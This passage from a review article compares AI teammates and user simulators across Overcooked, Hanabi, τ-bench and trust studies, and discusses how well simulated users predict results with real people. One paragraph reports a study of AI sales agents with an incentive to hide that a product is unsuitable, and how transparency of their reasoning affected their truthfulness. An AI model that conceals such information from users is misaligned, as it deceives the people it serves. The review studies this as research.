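That rival always walked anticlockwise. From recordings of the games, Li and colleagues concluded that people learned this easily and planned their own movements around it. COLE chose its route according to the situation, which made it harder to predict and led to more conflicts. The researchers consider the rival's good ratings partly a misconception, because it was the person who adapted. But the rival's teams with people also scored higher than COLE's, so being predictable was an advantage in that kitchen.

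A simple calculation shows how learning can reverse the order. Suppose a rigid agent earns 60 points a minute until its partner has learned its route, and 140 a minute from then on. A flexible agent earns 110 a minute throughout. If f is the fraction of the game that passes before the partner has learned the route, the rigid agent's average is

60f + 140(1 − f) = 140 − 80f

A proxy that never learns has f = 1, so the flexible agent wins 110 to 60. A person who learns the route in 20 seconds has f = 1/3 in a one-minute game, and the rigid agent wins, about 113 to 110. In a half-minute game the same person has f = 2/3, and the flexible agent wins 110 to about 87. Which agent wins can therefore depend on how quickly people learn and how long the researchers let them play.

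A fixed habit helps only if people can learn it easily. Carroll and colleagues' self-play agents were also inflexible in Coordination Ring, but people did worse with them than with the clone-trained agent. One possible reason is that coordinating with them required moving in different directions for different parts of the task, whereas the Maximum Entropy agent always went the same way.

### Fictitious Co-Play with simulated partners and people

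Strouse and colleagues tested a Fictitious Co-Play agent with three kinds of simulated partner: a human proxy, 60 self-play agents at different stages of training, and a group of untrained agents. It delivered the most soups with all three. It beat a clone-trained agent when each was paired with the proxy, even though the proxy was built the same way as the clone-trained agent's training partner.

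The researchers also trained versions of the agent with different pools of partners. The scores are average deliveries in 540-step games.

| Test partner | Full method | Fully trained partners only | Full method plus varied network designs | Fully trained partners with varied designs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human proxy | 10.6 | 4.7 | 9.9 | 7.0 |
| Self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 | 11.1 | 8.6 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 | 8.4 | 3.2 |

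Removing the earlier training stages cut deliveries with the proxy from 10.6 to 4.7. Varied network designs made up some of the loss, but added nothing when the earlier stages were in the pool. The number of separately trained partners mattered less. With the earlier stages included, a pool based on 128 self-play agents gave 10.8 deliveries, and one based on only four gave 8.4, still more than the 4.7 from 32 experts without the earlier stages.

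To test their agents with people, Strouse and colleagues recruited 114 US residents through Prolific, a website that finds paid participants for research. Each person played 20 one-minute games. In each of the five kitchens, they played four games, each with a different agent. After every two games, they said which partner they preferred and how strongly. They earned ten cents for each soup, so the average bonus of $6.74 implies about 67 soups a person, or just over three a game.

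People played with five agents: Fictitious Co-Play, the version without earlier training stages, a clone-trained agent, a self-play agent, and one from a population of 32 that trained together. They delivered significantly more soups with Fictitious Co-Play than with any other agent (p < .001 for each comparison), and it did at least as well as the main alternatives in every kitchen. The clone-trained agent beat self-play, as it had with the proxy. Leaving out the earlier training stages again greatly reduced performance. The main comparisons from simulation came out the same way with people, including the one that had guided the method's design.

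Recordings of the games suggest why the earlier stages help. People spent much of their time standing still, and so do clones and untrained or half-trained partners. Agents that train only with expert partners hardly ever see this. A half-trained network may help a teammate learn to cope with a slow beginner, even if it imitates beginners poorly in most respects.

The recordings also show less conflict with the winning agent. It moved in 35 per cent of time steps, more than the other agents in every kitchen except Forced Coordination, and Strouse and colleagues take this as a sign that it was blocked less often. In kitchens with two pots, it used the pot it preferred 55.5 per cent of the time. People also divided their use almost evenly, while the other agents strongly preferred one pot.

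### When studies with people disagree

Liang and colleagues got nearly the opposite result for Fictitious Co-Play. They recruited 80 people through Prolific to play one-minute games with nine agents in random order. The games took place in Counter Circuit and a new version of that kitchen with both onion and tomato soup. For each of four sources of training partners, they compared an agent trained directly with those partners to one trained with a generative model of them. The table gives the average team reward with people.

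| Source of training partners | Counter Circuit: direct | Counter Circuit: generative model | Two soups: direct | Two soups: generative model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious Co-Play | 26.2 | 57.9 | 34.4 | 65.4 |
| CoMeDi | 56.9 | 72.2 | 27.1 | 34.7 |
| Maximum Entropy training | 76.2 | 81.1 | 64.0 | 88.3 |
| Human recordings (clone) | 53.5 | 59.7 | 85.3 | 77.5 |

The generative model raised the average in seven of the eight comparisons and lowered it in one, with human recordings in the two-soup kitchen. That loss and the Maximum Entropy gain in Counter Circuit could be due to chance. The ninth agent, which trained with a generative model adjusted towards human play, had the highest average in both kitchens, 91.1 and 93.1. Liang and colleagues report that it led the strongest existing methods by 60 and 43 per cent, but the leads calculated from their scores are 20 and 9 per cent, and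 the second isn't statistically significant.

The clone-trained agent scored about twice as much as Fictitious Co-Play in Counter Circuit and two and a half times as much with two soups, whereas Fictitious Co-Play had done better in Strouse and colleagues' study. Liang and colleagues built their pool from 8 self-play agents instead of 32, trained the teammate for about a tenth as long with a different learning algorithm, and had more human recordings for the clone. Pool size alone probably does not explain the different results, because Strouse and colleagues' agent made only 1.5 fewer deliveries with the proxy when they cut their pool from 32 agents to 8.

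Other human rankings conflict as well. In Liang and colleagues' Counter Circuit games, the Maximum Entropy agent scored almost three times as high as Fictitious Co-Play. Wang and colleagues checked their test partners against results from 145 people, in which Fictitious Co-Play ranked above Maximum Entropy training in the same kitchen. COLE came fourth of five there, but it had beaten both methods in Counter Circuit in its developers' study. A single simulated test could not reproduce all of these rankings.

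The disagreement could come from the people or from the agents. Liang and colleagues' appendix provides some evidence, with results from an earlier round of games with people that covered six of the same methods. Scores changed a good deal between rounds. For example, the generative version of Fictitious Co-Play averaged 77.8 in Counter Circuit in the earlier round and 57.9 in the later one. But the methods' ranking hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.94 between rounds in each kitchen.

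Rankings by people can therefore be quite stable within one team's work, even though the researchers may have retrained some agents between rounds. This stability points to differences between teams' versions of a method as a likely cause of the conflicts. As a rough standard for simulated partners, a test with a rank correlation of about 0.9 agrees with people nearly as well as one round of human games agreed with the next. Wang and colleagues' human proxy was well below that in Counter Circuit, at 0.60.

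The earlier round also included an agent whose poor results with simulated partners were a useful warning of trouble with people. Liang and colleagues had adjusted all parts of one generative model to human recordings. The agent trained with that model averaged 91.8 with people in Counter Circuit but only 34.1 in the two-soup kitchen, for which they had just 11 recordings. They later found that limiting more strictly how far the model could move from its original settings largely fixed the problem in simulation.

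Testing with more than one kind of simulated partner also helped. The clone-trained agent and the adjusted generative version performed almost equally well with the human proxy, but the generative version did better with a group of self-play agents, as it did with people in Counter Circuit. Although rankings based on self-play partners were poor in Wang and colleagues' comparison, here these partners had the advantage of not sharing the clone's peculiarities. If two such different tests give conflicting results for a pair of agents, that is a good reason to test those agents with people.

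### New kitchens, changing strategies and hidden goals

Zhang and colleagues tested their agent with people in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, two kitchens where it had never trained. They recruited 73 people through Prolific. Each played 200 steps with six agents in random order and answered questions about each partner.

The new agent scored significantly higher on average than the five other agents tested. People also rated it the most adaptable, the least frustrating and the least likely to get in their way. It had also ranked first in simulation, both with the human proxy and in cross-play with agents trained separately by the same method. The result is strong because the agent was new to the test kitchen, while four of the other five had trained in it.

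Two classic kitchens are a small sample of unfamiliar ones. Zhang and colleagues also tested the agents in simulation, using 100 generated kitchens that no agent had trained in. The four agents that had each learned a single kitchen failed. The new agent outperformed the remaining agent, which had also trained across many kitchens, but through self-play. Nobody has tested this wider result with people.

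A person may also change strategy mid-game. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) introduces TALENTS, an agent that sorts partners' styles into groups and keeps checking which group best predicts its current partner's moves. Its method allows for a limited number of switches between groups, so the agent can revise an early judgement later in the game. The tests use a harder version of *Overcooked* with two recipes, three cooking stations, time limits on orders and a bonus for fast delivery.

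TALENTS trained without human data. It did better overall than existing methods with unfamiliar simulated partners, and it also got the best results in an online study with people. This is more informative than another win in Cramped Room would be, because in the harder kitchen the two cooks have more ways to divide the work and more reasons to change plans.

All these agents knew that the final goal was soup. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) tested an assistant that has to work out the goal itself. A person builds a structure in the video game Minecraft, and the assistant helps without being told what the finished structure should look like. There are more than 10^400 possible goals, too many to list and compare one by one.

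The assistant learns with a simulated human builder. Its neural network predicts the person's next actions and which changes to the structure will earn reward. A search procedure then uses these predictions to plan under uncertainty. In simulation, the assistant outperformed others trained by imitation or by reinforcement learning without planning. It also significantly reduced the number of actions real participants needed to complete a building.

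This is the most direct evidence that training with a simulated person can produce a teammate that helps with a hidden final goal. The number of actions saved is a sensible measure of help but only an indirect measure of inference, because an assistant could save some work before it had any idea what the person was making. For example, it could finish a row of blocks or fill in a floor, which many different buildings would need.

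### Scores and preferences

In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) found that people can judge a teammate very differently from what the score suggests. Hanabi players see one another's cards but not their own, and must rely on a limited number of hints. Participants played with two AI partners without knowing which was which. One was SmartBot, which followed rules written by a programmer. The other had learned through Other-Play, Hu and colleagues' version of self-play, which discourages agents from relying on arbitrary conventions.

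The teams' scores did not differ significantly between the two partners. People nevertheless clearly preferred SmartBot and rated it higher on nearly every subjective measure, including teamwork and trust. They generally viewed the learned agent negatively.

The kitchen studies contain milder examples of participants' preferences differing from game results. In Strouse and colleagues' study, participants delivered about as many soups with the clone-trained agent as with the agent from the population of 32, but significantly preferred the clone-trained one (p = .003). In Liang and colleagues' study, the agent trained with CoMeDi's partners received high ratings in Counter Circuit, although several agents outscored it. In the COLE study, participants chose COLE over the Maximum Entropy agent in their final comparison, although the Maximum Entropy agent did better in Coordination Ring.

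Part of the reason is that a person can make up for a bad teammate. Liang and colleagues point out that people narrow the gap between agents by doing more of the task themselves. The score then stays fairly high while the experience gets worse. An agent may also earn plenty of points by doing most of the cooking itself, without being a good partner. One participant complained that the clone-trained agent "did everything by himself" and ignored the onions laid out for it.

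Researchers can use a simulated cook's actions and score to measure collisions, idle time and each side's share of the work. The simulation has no frustration to report and cannot refuse to play again. Researchers could train it to stop cooperating with annoying teammates, but they would first need to learn from people what is annoying. A language model playing the user could give a rating on request, but the rating would be useful only if it matched those of real users. The excessive cheerfulness that the Aptima researchers found is a reason to doubt that it would.

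Human ratings also have problems. Li and colleagues discarded 18 of their 148 questionnaires because they were incomplete or gave very negative scores, such as zero for everything. Some of the students who filled them in may have been careless, but others may have really disliked their partners, and discarding their ratings would make the agents seem more pleasant than they were.

### What a minute with a stranger can show

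The kitchen experiments measure first meetings, and very short ones.

| Study | People | Agents each person met | Play with one agent in one kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carroll and colleagues | 60, Mechanical Turk | 1 | 1 minute |
| Strouse and colleagues | 114, Prolific | 5 | 1 minute |
| Li and colleagues | 130, students | 2 | 1 minute |
| Liang and colleagues | 80, Prolific | 9 | 1 minute |
| Zhang and colleagues | 73, Prolific | 6 | 200 steps |

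This design has strengths for comparing how agents cope with strangers. Random order spreads the effects of practice across the agents, and the larger studies collected enough games to detect moderate differences. Large effects found in simulation, such as the damage from removing earlier training stages, also appeared with people. Small differences between leading methods are much less reliable because they can depend on the kitchen or on how researchers implemented a rival's method.

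A minute is too short to show how partners get used to working together. Liang and colleagues found that people's scores rose over successive games, but about half of their participants were new to *Overcooked* and changed partners between games, so they may have been learning the game rather than the agent's habits. Carroll and colleagues' participants kept one partner for all five kitchens, which gave them more time to learn its habits. The extra time would help agents that are awkward to play with, and may be another reason why self-play trailed by less with people than with the proxy.

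Participants in these studies also had little reason to pursue any goal other than making soup. Strouse and colleagues paid them for each soup, and Li and colleagues paid a bonus for reaching a target in each kitchen. These payments kept participants' goals close to the reward that the agents had trained on, which is useful for a fair comparison but removes one of the main difficulties of helping a person. Someone cooking at home may care about the mess, want to do the enjoyable part themselves or decide halfway through to make something else.

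The samples were narrow too. Strouse and colleagues recruited only US residents with good records in earlier Prolific studies. Liang and colleagues warn that people recruited through Prolific may not represent the wider public, and 83 per cent of the participants in their study were under 38. An older person with slower reactions, or someone who rarely uses a keyboard, might need a different kind of teammate.

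Longer partnerships would show whether a teammate that performs best in the first minute still does so once people know it. Simmons and colleagues' planned lunar-lander study could partly test this, because each participant will fly 20 times with every teammate. Comparing early and late flights could show whether people learn to work around an agent's habits and whether that changes which agent is best.

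## Studies that run the same tasks with simulated and real users

In the kitchen experiments, researchers often tested their agents with simulated partners and with people at different times, and sometimes changed the agents in between. Studies of language-model assistants make a stricter comparison by testing the same agent on the same tasks with a user simulator and with people, so that only the user changes. If the agent's success rate then differs by more than chance would explain, the difference measures the simulator's error in predicting how the agent performs with people. This tests predictive validity directly, whereas a resemblance between simulated and human behaviour is only a reason to expect it.

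### τ-bench

Most of these studies use τ-bench, a set of 165 customer-service tasks, 115 for an online shop and 50 for an airline. The agent is a language model that can look up and change records in a database and has to follow the company's written policy. The user has private instructions, which the agent has to learn through dialogue. In one task, the user wants to exchange a keyboard for one with clicky switches and a thermostat for one that works with Google Home. If the shop has no full-size, backlit clicky keyboard, the user wants to exchange only the thermostat.

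When the conversation ends, a program checks whether the database matches the one correct final state and whether the agent's messages contained any information the user had asked for. The task counts as a success only if both checks pass.

A language model normally plays the user in these tasks, but researchers can put a person in its place without changing anything else. They know the person's goal because they assigned it. The drawback is that the participant is playing a part, so they lose nothing if, for example, the agent sends the wrong keyboard.

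In a later version, τ²-bench, the user can also act on the shared system. For instance, to fix a phone that can't send pictures, the agent may have to ask the user to turn off airplane mode. This is closer to the shared tasks of the kitchen and the lunar lander, because the user has to act as well as talk.

### Success rates with simulators and with people

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), Zhou, Sun and colleagues ran all 165 tasks with 451 people in the United States and with 31 user simulators. The agent, always OpenAI's GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6 per cent of the time with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose language models that simulated users, reaching 77.8 per cent with some. The human figure comes from 495 conversations, three per task, so chance would move it by only about 4 points either way.

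Four simulators trained specifically to imitate users or human conversation produced lower success rates than real users did. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty following complicated instructions rather than to greater realism.

The comparison may understate how much easier the general-purpose simulators were for agents than real users. Zhou and colleagues kept only conversations that a language-model judge had approved for good role-playing and careful survey answers. This filter was more likely to exclude people who misread their instructions or made up details, and an agent would probably have struggled with them. Carroll and colleagues' filter on kitchen recordings had a similar effect.

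An overall success rate can also hide errors that cancel out. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, looked for these by sorting the shop tasks by difficulty. They ran each task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and user, which gave six levels, from no successes to five. They picked three tasks from each level and gave these 18 tasks to participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, with GPT-4o still as the agent. They then calculated

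calibration error = Σ wᵢ · |hᵢ − sᵢ|

where hᵢ and sᵢ are the success rates with people and with simulated users at level i, and wᵢ is that level's share of the human conversations.

With US participants the agent succeeded 45.2 per cent of the time, against 50.0 per cent in simulation. The averages differ by 4.8 points, but the calibration error is 15.1 points. On the hardest tasks, where the agent had never succeeded with a simulated user, it succeeded with 30.8 per cent of people. On tasks where it had succeeded three times out of five in simulation, it succeeded only 39.0 per cent of the time with people.

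Some of this pattern would probably appear even if Seshadri and colleagues had repeated the simulation instead of recruiting people, because they used the same five runs to sort the tasks and to set the simulated success rates. A task that the agent completes 20 per cent of the time has about a one-in-three chance (0.8⁵) of failing all five runs. It would then go into the hardest group with a success rate of zero, and a later test could not give a lower rate. Zhou and colleagues' version of the measure is less prone to this because they set each task's difficulty by its average over all the simulators.

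The choice of language model for the simulated user also changes the result. Over all 115 shop tasks, Seshadri and colleagues' agent succeeded 67.0 per cent of the time when Anthropic's Sonnet 3.7 played the user and 75.9 per cent when the newer Sonnet 4.5 did. These rates aren't comparable with the 45.2 per cent, which comes from the 18 selected tasks. Each is an average of three runs that varied by about 3.5 points, so the size of the shift is uncertain. But a developer who switched to a newer simulator between testing two versions of an agent could mistake such a shift for an improvement in the agent.

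If such errors were equal for every agent, comparisons between agents would still hold. Neither study can show whether they are equal, because each used only one agent with people. Zhou and colleagues repeated part of their simulation with a second agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the simulators kept much the same order of likeness to people, but no one talked to that agent. There is therefore good evidence that simulated users produce inaccurate measurements of an agent's level of success, but whether they also put competing agents in the wrong order is still largely untested on τ-bench.

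### What the simulated users do differently

In one of Zhou and colleagues' shop tasks, a customer wants to return an air purifier. When asked for a name and postcode, the human participant typed only "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences, said it didn't remember the order number, and later confirmed the item, the order and the refund method in a single message. GPT-4o finished in three turns, while the person took eight.

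Overall, 29 per cent of people's turns were three words or fewer, compared with 1 per cent of GPT-4o's. GPT-4o used a polite word such as "please" or "thanks" in 49 per cent of its turns, while people did so in 15.3 per cent. GPT-4o also changed its approach more than twice as often as people, who were more likely to repeat a phrase such as "wrong reservation" or complain. Zhou and colleagues counted these reactions by matching words, without checking that the agent had just made a mistake, so the counts only roughly measure how users respond to errors.

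To score the likeness, they compared each simulator's rate M for a habit with the human rate H:

likeness = 100 · 2 · min(M, H) / (M + H)

GPT-4o's politeness rate gives a score of 2 × 15.3 / 64.3, or about 48 out of 100. The researchers averaged such scores within four groups: style, how the user gives information, how the user asks for clarification, and how the user reacts to errors. The table shows the average of the four groups and the calibration error for a few users.

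| User | Likeness of behaviour (0–100) | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| People, compared with other people | 92 | 8.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 73 | 11.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 72 | 17.2 |
| GPT-4o | 66 | 9.6 |
| HumanLM-opinion, trained to imitate people | 35 | 19.2 |

The model that behaved least like people also predicted success poorly. Among the better models, however, behaving more like people did not reliably mean predicting better. GPT-4o behaved less like people than GPT-5.1 did, yet its predictions were almost as good as those from a second group of people. GPT-4o's politeness evidently had little effect on whether this agent found the right order.

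Telling a simulator to act more naturally does not reliably make it behave more like a real user. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express doubt and show frustration. On 50 tasks, the share of its turns that were polite fell from 44 to 28 per cent, closer to the 11 per cent for people. But it now expressed uncertainty about twice as often as people did, and its calibration error rose from 18 to 29 points. This was one prompt for one model, so better instructions may exist.

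The causes of failure also differ between simulated and real users. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations from each group. With simulated users, they blamed the agent alone for 48.9 per cent of failures and the user alone for 40.0 per cent. With real users, they blamed the agent for 24.5 per cent and the user for 62.2 per cent. These users had misunderstood the task or done only part of it. A developer working from the simulated failures would focus on the agent's own mistakes, when it might be more useful to build an agent that notices when a customer is confused.

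### Whose behaviour the simulator matches

Seshadri and colleagues recruited about 40 people for most groups. In the United States, they compared White participants who mostly speak Standard American English with Black participants who mostly speak African American Vernacular English. The results below are for people aged 18 to 34, the only age group they recruited in all four countries.

| Participants aged 18–34 | Calibration error (points) | Success rate |
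|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 13.0 | 49.2% |
| Kenya | 15.6 | 43.5% |
| Nigeria | 17.6 | 43.7% |
| India | 18.9 | 46.2% |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 18.9 | 41.0% |

The agent's success rate did not differ significantly between countries, but it did between the two American groups. Across all ages, the agent succeeded with 50.6 per cent of the Standard American English speakers and 39.4 per cent of the other American group (p < .001), after adjustment for age, education, task difficulty and experience with AI. Among people over 55, the rates were 52.1 and 33.4 per cent, though the second comes from only 22 people.

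Race and dialect coincide completely in this sample, so the study can't separate the effect of how people write from other differences between the groups. The two groups' messages were about equally long and polite, so neither length nor politeness explains the difference in results.

A group's larger calibration error follows partly from its lower success rate. Seshadri and colleagues compared every group with the same simulated results, which average 50 per cent because of how they chose the tasks. Speakers of African American Vernacular English had a success rate 10.6 points below that average, and this shortfall makes up about half of their 20.3-point error. Even so, a company that tested its agent only with this simulator would not find out that the agent served some customers much worse than others.

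Adjusting the simulator reduced its error for some groups and increased it for others. When Seshadri and colleagues told the simulator to be less polite, the error fell by 4.9 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English and by 6.2 for Indian participants, but rose by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English. Giving it a local name and city reduced the error for India by 7.9 points and increased it for Kenya by 8.6. Some of these changes may be noise, because they re-sorted the tasks into difficulty levels each time, and 11 of the 18 tasks changed level with the less polite simulator. These results provide little evidence that a sentence about nationality makes a language model stand in for the people of that country.

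### Ratings from simulated users

Developers also use simulated users to rate agents. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5.1 fill in the same survey as their participants, about the same conversations. Its ratings were 1.11 steps higher than the participants' on a three-step scale for how human-like the agent was, and 0.83 steps higher on a five-step scale for willingness to use the agent again. It rated task completion slightly lower than they did. Because the conversations were the same, smoother dialogue can't explain the higher ratings. The other models they examined generally overrated the agent in the same way, which fits the excessive cheerfulness that Aptima found in simulated teams.

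The benchmark's automatic check can't replace human judgment. Participants judged the agent successful in 70.6 per cent of the conversations that the check had marked as failures, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33 per cent of those that the check had passed. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to a weakness in the check, which accepts only one final state of the database and can't distinguish a completed task from a correct refusal. Some of the disagreement may be due to participants' mistakes, since they couldn't inspect the database and might not have noticed an exchange for the wrong item. People are best placed to judge whether the agent was pleasant to deal with, but they can't always tell whether it did what they asked.

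### Do simulated users respond to changes as people do?

A simulator that gets the overall level of a behavior wrong could still help a designer if it reacted to changes in the agent as people do. Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, tested this for trust, using an earlier experiment called Rel-A.I. Its 50 participants saw a question and only the opening of an AI's answer, such as "I'm certain it's" or "I'm not sure it's". They then chose whether to rely on the hidden answer or look up the answer themselves. The questions covered five subjects, and the openings expressed strong, moderate or weak certainty.

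Wang and Hu gave the 90 published questions to open language models with up to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). In the more careful of their two procedures, they recorded the probability the model assigned to relying on the answer, with the two options presented in both orders. The table shows the percentage of the time that people and two of these models relied on the answer.

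| Certainty and subject | People | Mistral Small | Qwen 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, mathematics | 90.1 | 43.2 | 55.2 |
| Strong, law | 83.3 | 33.4 | 1.8 |
| Moderate, mathematics | 58.5 | 35.0 | 48.8 |
| Moderate, law | 49.6 | 23.7 | 0.3 |
| Weak, mathematics | 14.6 | 13.5 | 0.9 |
| Weak, law | 7.3 | 7.3 | 0.0 |

Both models relied more on confident answers, as people did. Mistral Small, the most accurate of those tested in this way, was off by an average of 22.5 points across all 15 combinations of subject and certainty. Its average error on the differences between subjects was 8.3 points. Wang and Hu estimate that a repeat of the experiment with 50 new people would be off by about 3.5 points. Assuming that the subject makes no difference gives an error of 4.6 points, so for comparing subjects, a designer would have done better without the simulation.

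Qwen 72B put the 15 combinations of certainty and subject in nearly the same order as people did, but the rank correlation of 0.87 is misleading. Almost all of it comes from certainty, since a rule that predicts the average human reliance at each level of certainty and ignores the subject reaches 0.94. Qwen greatly exaggerated the effect of subject. For strongly worded answers, people relied on the AI 6.8 points more in mathematics than in law, while Qwen relied on it 53.4 points more.

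The original records weren't available, so Wang and Hu compared the models with a published table of averages and had to guess which opening went with which question. They also treated every decision as independent in their estimate for a repeat, though each person made many. These problems are too small to explain an error of 22.5 points. A bigger limitation is that they tested none of the leading commercial models.

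The distinction between getting an effect's direction right and getting its size right is the basis of HumanStudy-Bench, which Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation*, built from 12 published experiments in psychology and economics. Ten language models took the participants' places. The first of its two measures, the Probability Alignment Score, asks whether the human and simulated data support the same conclusion:

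PAS = π_h · π_a + (1 − π_h)(1 − π_a)

Here π_h is the probability, given the human data, that an effect exists, and π_a is the same probability given the simulated data. If these are 0.95 and 0.90, the score is 0.86. If the effect is unlikely given the simulated data, with π_a at 0.10, the score drops to 0.14. A longer version treats positive and negative effects as separate conclusions, so that a strong effect in the wrong direction also scores low.

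The second measure, the Effect Consistency Score, compares sizes:

ECS = 1 − MSE / V

MSE is the average squared difference between the simulated and human effect sizes, and V is what that average would be if the two sets were unrelated. A perfect match scores 1 and an unrelated set scores about 0.

The highest score any configuration reached was 0.589 on the first measure and only 0.292 on the second. Where the human study had found an effect, half of the simulated results showed no effect or the opposite one. Of the simulated effects in the right direction, 54 per cent were less than half or more than twice the size of the human effect. Adding a life story to each simulated participant's age and occupation made no difference on average, because it improved the match for some effects and worsened it for others. The experiments are mostly questionnaires and simple money games, so the figures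 are weak evidence about any particular shared task. They do suggest that a simulator that reproduces one human tendency may not reproduce another.

*Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions* (Cohen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares how an AI's design affects simulated and real users in live conversations where the user and the AI want partly different things. In two scenarios, a job candidate negotiates salary and starting date with an AI hiring manager. In three others, the AI has a reason to hide something, such as a sales agent that would earn more by not mentioning that a product is unsuitable. Cohen and colleagues ran 2,000 conversations with simulated users, then recruited 290 people for the same scenarios. The design features they varied included transparency, meaning whether the user could sometimes read the AI's private reasoning.

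In the simulated job negotiations, the user's personality had the strongest influence. Agreeable candidates were more sympathetic in tone and won fewer points. With real participants, the AI's design mattered more, especially its transparency. This contrast is weaker than it looks, because the researchers set the simulated users' personalities to high or low, while 265 of the 290 real participants were high in agreeableness. With so few disagreeable people, the researchers were unlikely to detect a strong effect of that trait.

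The transparency results are more informative because the researchers controlled transparency in both settings. In the sales scenario, showing the AI's reasoning lowered its truthfulness in simulation, as rated by a language model, but raised it in conversations with people. The participants, however, found the transparent AI less truthful, perhaps because they could read its motives for hiding things. A designer using only the simulation would have missed both the improvement and the distrust. But each scenario had only 58 participants, divided among several versions of the AI, and the method of analysis does not test for statistical significance, so the reversal needs to be replicated.

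### Obeying instructions and resembling a person

A user simulator may fail to follow the benchmark's instructions, or it may follow them and still be unlike any customer. Many complaints about simulators don't distinguish between these two faults. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) measures only whether simulators follow their instructions, which it calls functional fidelity, and involves no human participants. Jain and Sandhu ran seven simulators on 375 τ²-bench tasks with GPT-5.5 as the agent. For each task, a language model wrote four to eight checks based on the simulator's instructions, and the simulator passed only if it met all that applied. This standard is demanding, because a simulator that meets each of six independent checks 97 per cent of the time passes only about 83 per cent of its conversations.

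The same agent's average score ranged from 64.4 to 79.6 per cent depending on the simulator. The simulated user broke its instructions in 24.4 per cent of the conversations in which the agent succeeded, most often by giving information before the agent asked for it. One simulator opened with its name and telephone number, although its instructions were to wait.

This kind of breach lowered the agent's success rate by only about 4 points on average. But in successful conversations with a user who volunteered too much, the agent made about one fewer tool call and asked fewer questions. An agent trained with such users would earn full reward without practising how to find out what a person wants, which is the skill that matters for a teammate that has to infer intent.

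Another breach occurs only in tasks where the user can act. One simulated customer said it was turning off airplane mode but never did, so the phone stayed offline. In 54 of the phone-support conversations, the user failed to make a required change, and 23 of these conversations still passed every automated check.

Following instructions sometimes makes a simulated user more realistic. The instructions in τ²-bench require users to give out details gradually, and people in Zhou and colleagues' study did so more gradually than the simulators. But obedience and realism can also conflict. Participants in Seshadri and colleagues' study caused most of the failures in their conversations by misunderstanding or neglecting instructions, and a simulator that copied them faithfully would score badly on UserProxyBench. A perfectly obedient simulator gives every agent the same well-defined test, but that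 test leaves out confused customers. Jain and Sandhu acknowledge this and recommend their score as an addition to tests with people.

### The case for keeping simulators

None of these researchers wants to abandon simulated users. The most obvious reason is that simulators are cheap and save many hours of human time. Among Jain and Sandhu's simulators with pass rates above 84 per cent, the cheapest cost under two cents a conversation, or about $7 for all 375 tasks. Seshadri and colleagues allowed people 35 to 40 minutes for four tasks, and at that pace 375 conversations would take nearly 60 hours. One training round of 64,000 conversations would cost about $1,100 with the simulator, but would take people around 10,000 hours.

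Zhou and colleagues propose that researchers use simulators to compare many agents, then have people do a smaller set of tasks that covers every subject area and both easy and hard cases, and report whether the ranking of the agents holds. Researchers would improve the simulator with one set of human conversations and evaluate it with another.

The check on rankings is the most valuable part of this proposal, because simulators could plausibly rank agents incorrectly. Suppose one agent asks good questions and succeeds with 70 per cent of people, while another asks few and succeeds with 55 per cent. A simulator that volunteers every detail might raise the first agent's success rate to 75 per cent and the second's to 78, because the second gains more from not having to ask. A test of a single agent can't detect this reversal, however large the test is. Several simulators could also agree on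 the wrong ranking if they all volunteer too much.

### From dialogue to joint physical control

Zhou and colleagues warn that their results may not extend even to other kinds of computer work, such as coding. None of these studies involved people and machines moving something together. In τ-bench, each side waits for the other to finish, so a ten-second delay in the user's answer has no effect. But a pilot whose correction comes a fifth of a second late may crash the lander. The faults these studies measured, such as politeness and early disclosure, also have no obvious equivalent when a person acts by pressing keys.

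The direction of the error may also differ between tasks. General-purpose language models mostly made the task too easy, because they were more helpful than real customers. The cloned cooks in *Overcooked* could make it too hard, because they never learned an awkward agent's habits. A researcher who subtracted 14 points from every simulated score, based on τ-bench, would have no good reason to expect more accurate predictions in *Overcooked*.

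The phone-support tasks in τ²-bench are the closest to joint control, because the agent and the user both change the state of the phone. All seven of Jain and Sandhu's simulators had their lowest pass rates on these tasks. Much of that may be due to talking too soon rather than to mistakes in acting. We don't know how people would have compared, because there were no human participants.

The method does carry over. A lunar-lander or kitchen study could fix the starting positions and the trained teammates, vary only whether the partner is simulated or human, and compare the results situation by situation instead of in one average. It would need at least two teammates to test whether they rank the same with simulated and human partners, and a varied enough group of participants to show which kinds of people the simulated partner fails to represent. Simmons and colleagues' planned experiment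 has much of this design and could provide the first such close comparison for a task in which both partners operate the controls.

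## Mathematical results on wrong models of the human

A simulated user that behaves unlike real ones misleads the researcher who tests with it. If the teammate itself uses a model of the person, an error in that model can make the teammate pursue the wrong goal. Researchers have studied this problem mainly with proofs and simulations, where they can set the person's true goal and the exact size of the error. A nearly correct model of a person often gives a nearly correct estimate of what that person wants, but there is no general guarantee, and some errors do far more damage than others of the same size.

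### Working backwards from actions to goals

Reward inference, or inverse reinforcement learning, runs in the opposite direction from reinforcement learning: it starts with behaviour and looks for the reward that explains it. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, study the most common method. The teammate describes each possible goal by one or more numbers, θ, such as the position of the pad where a pilot wants to land. Its human model, π̃, gives the probability of each action for every θ. The teammate then picks the θ that makes the recorded actions most probable:

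θ̃ = the θ that maximizes Σ_t log π̃(a_t | s_t; θ)

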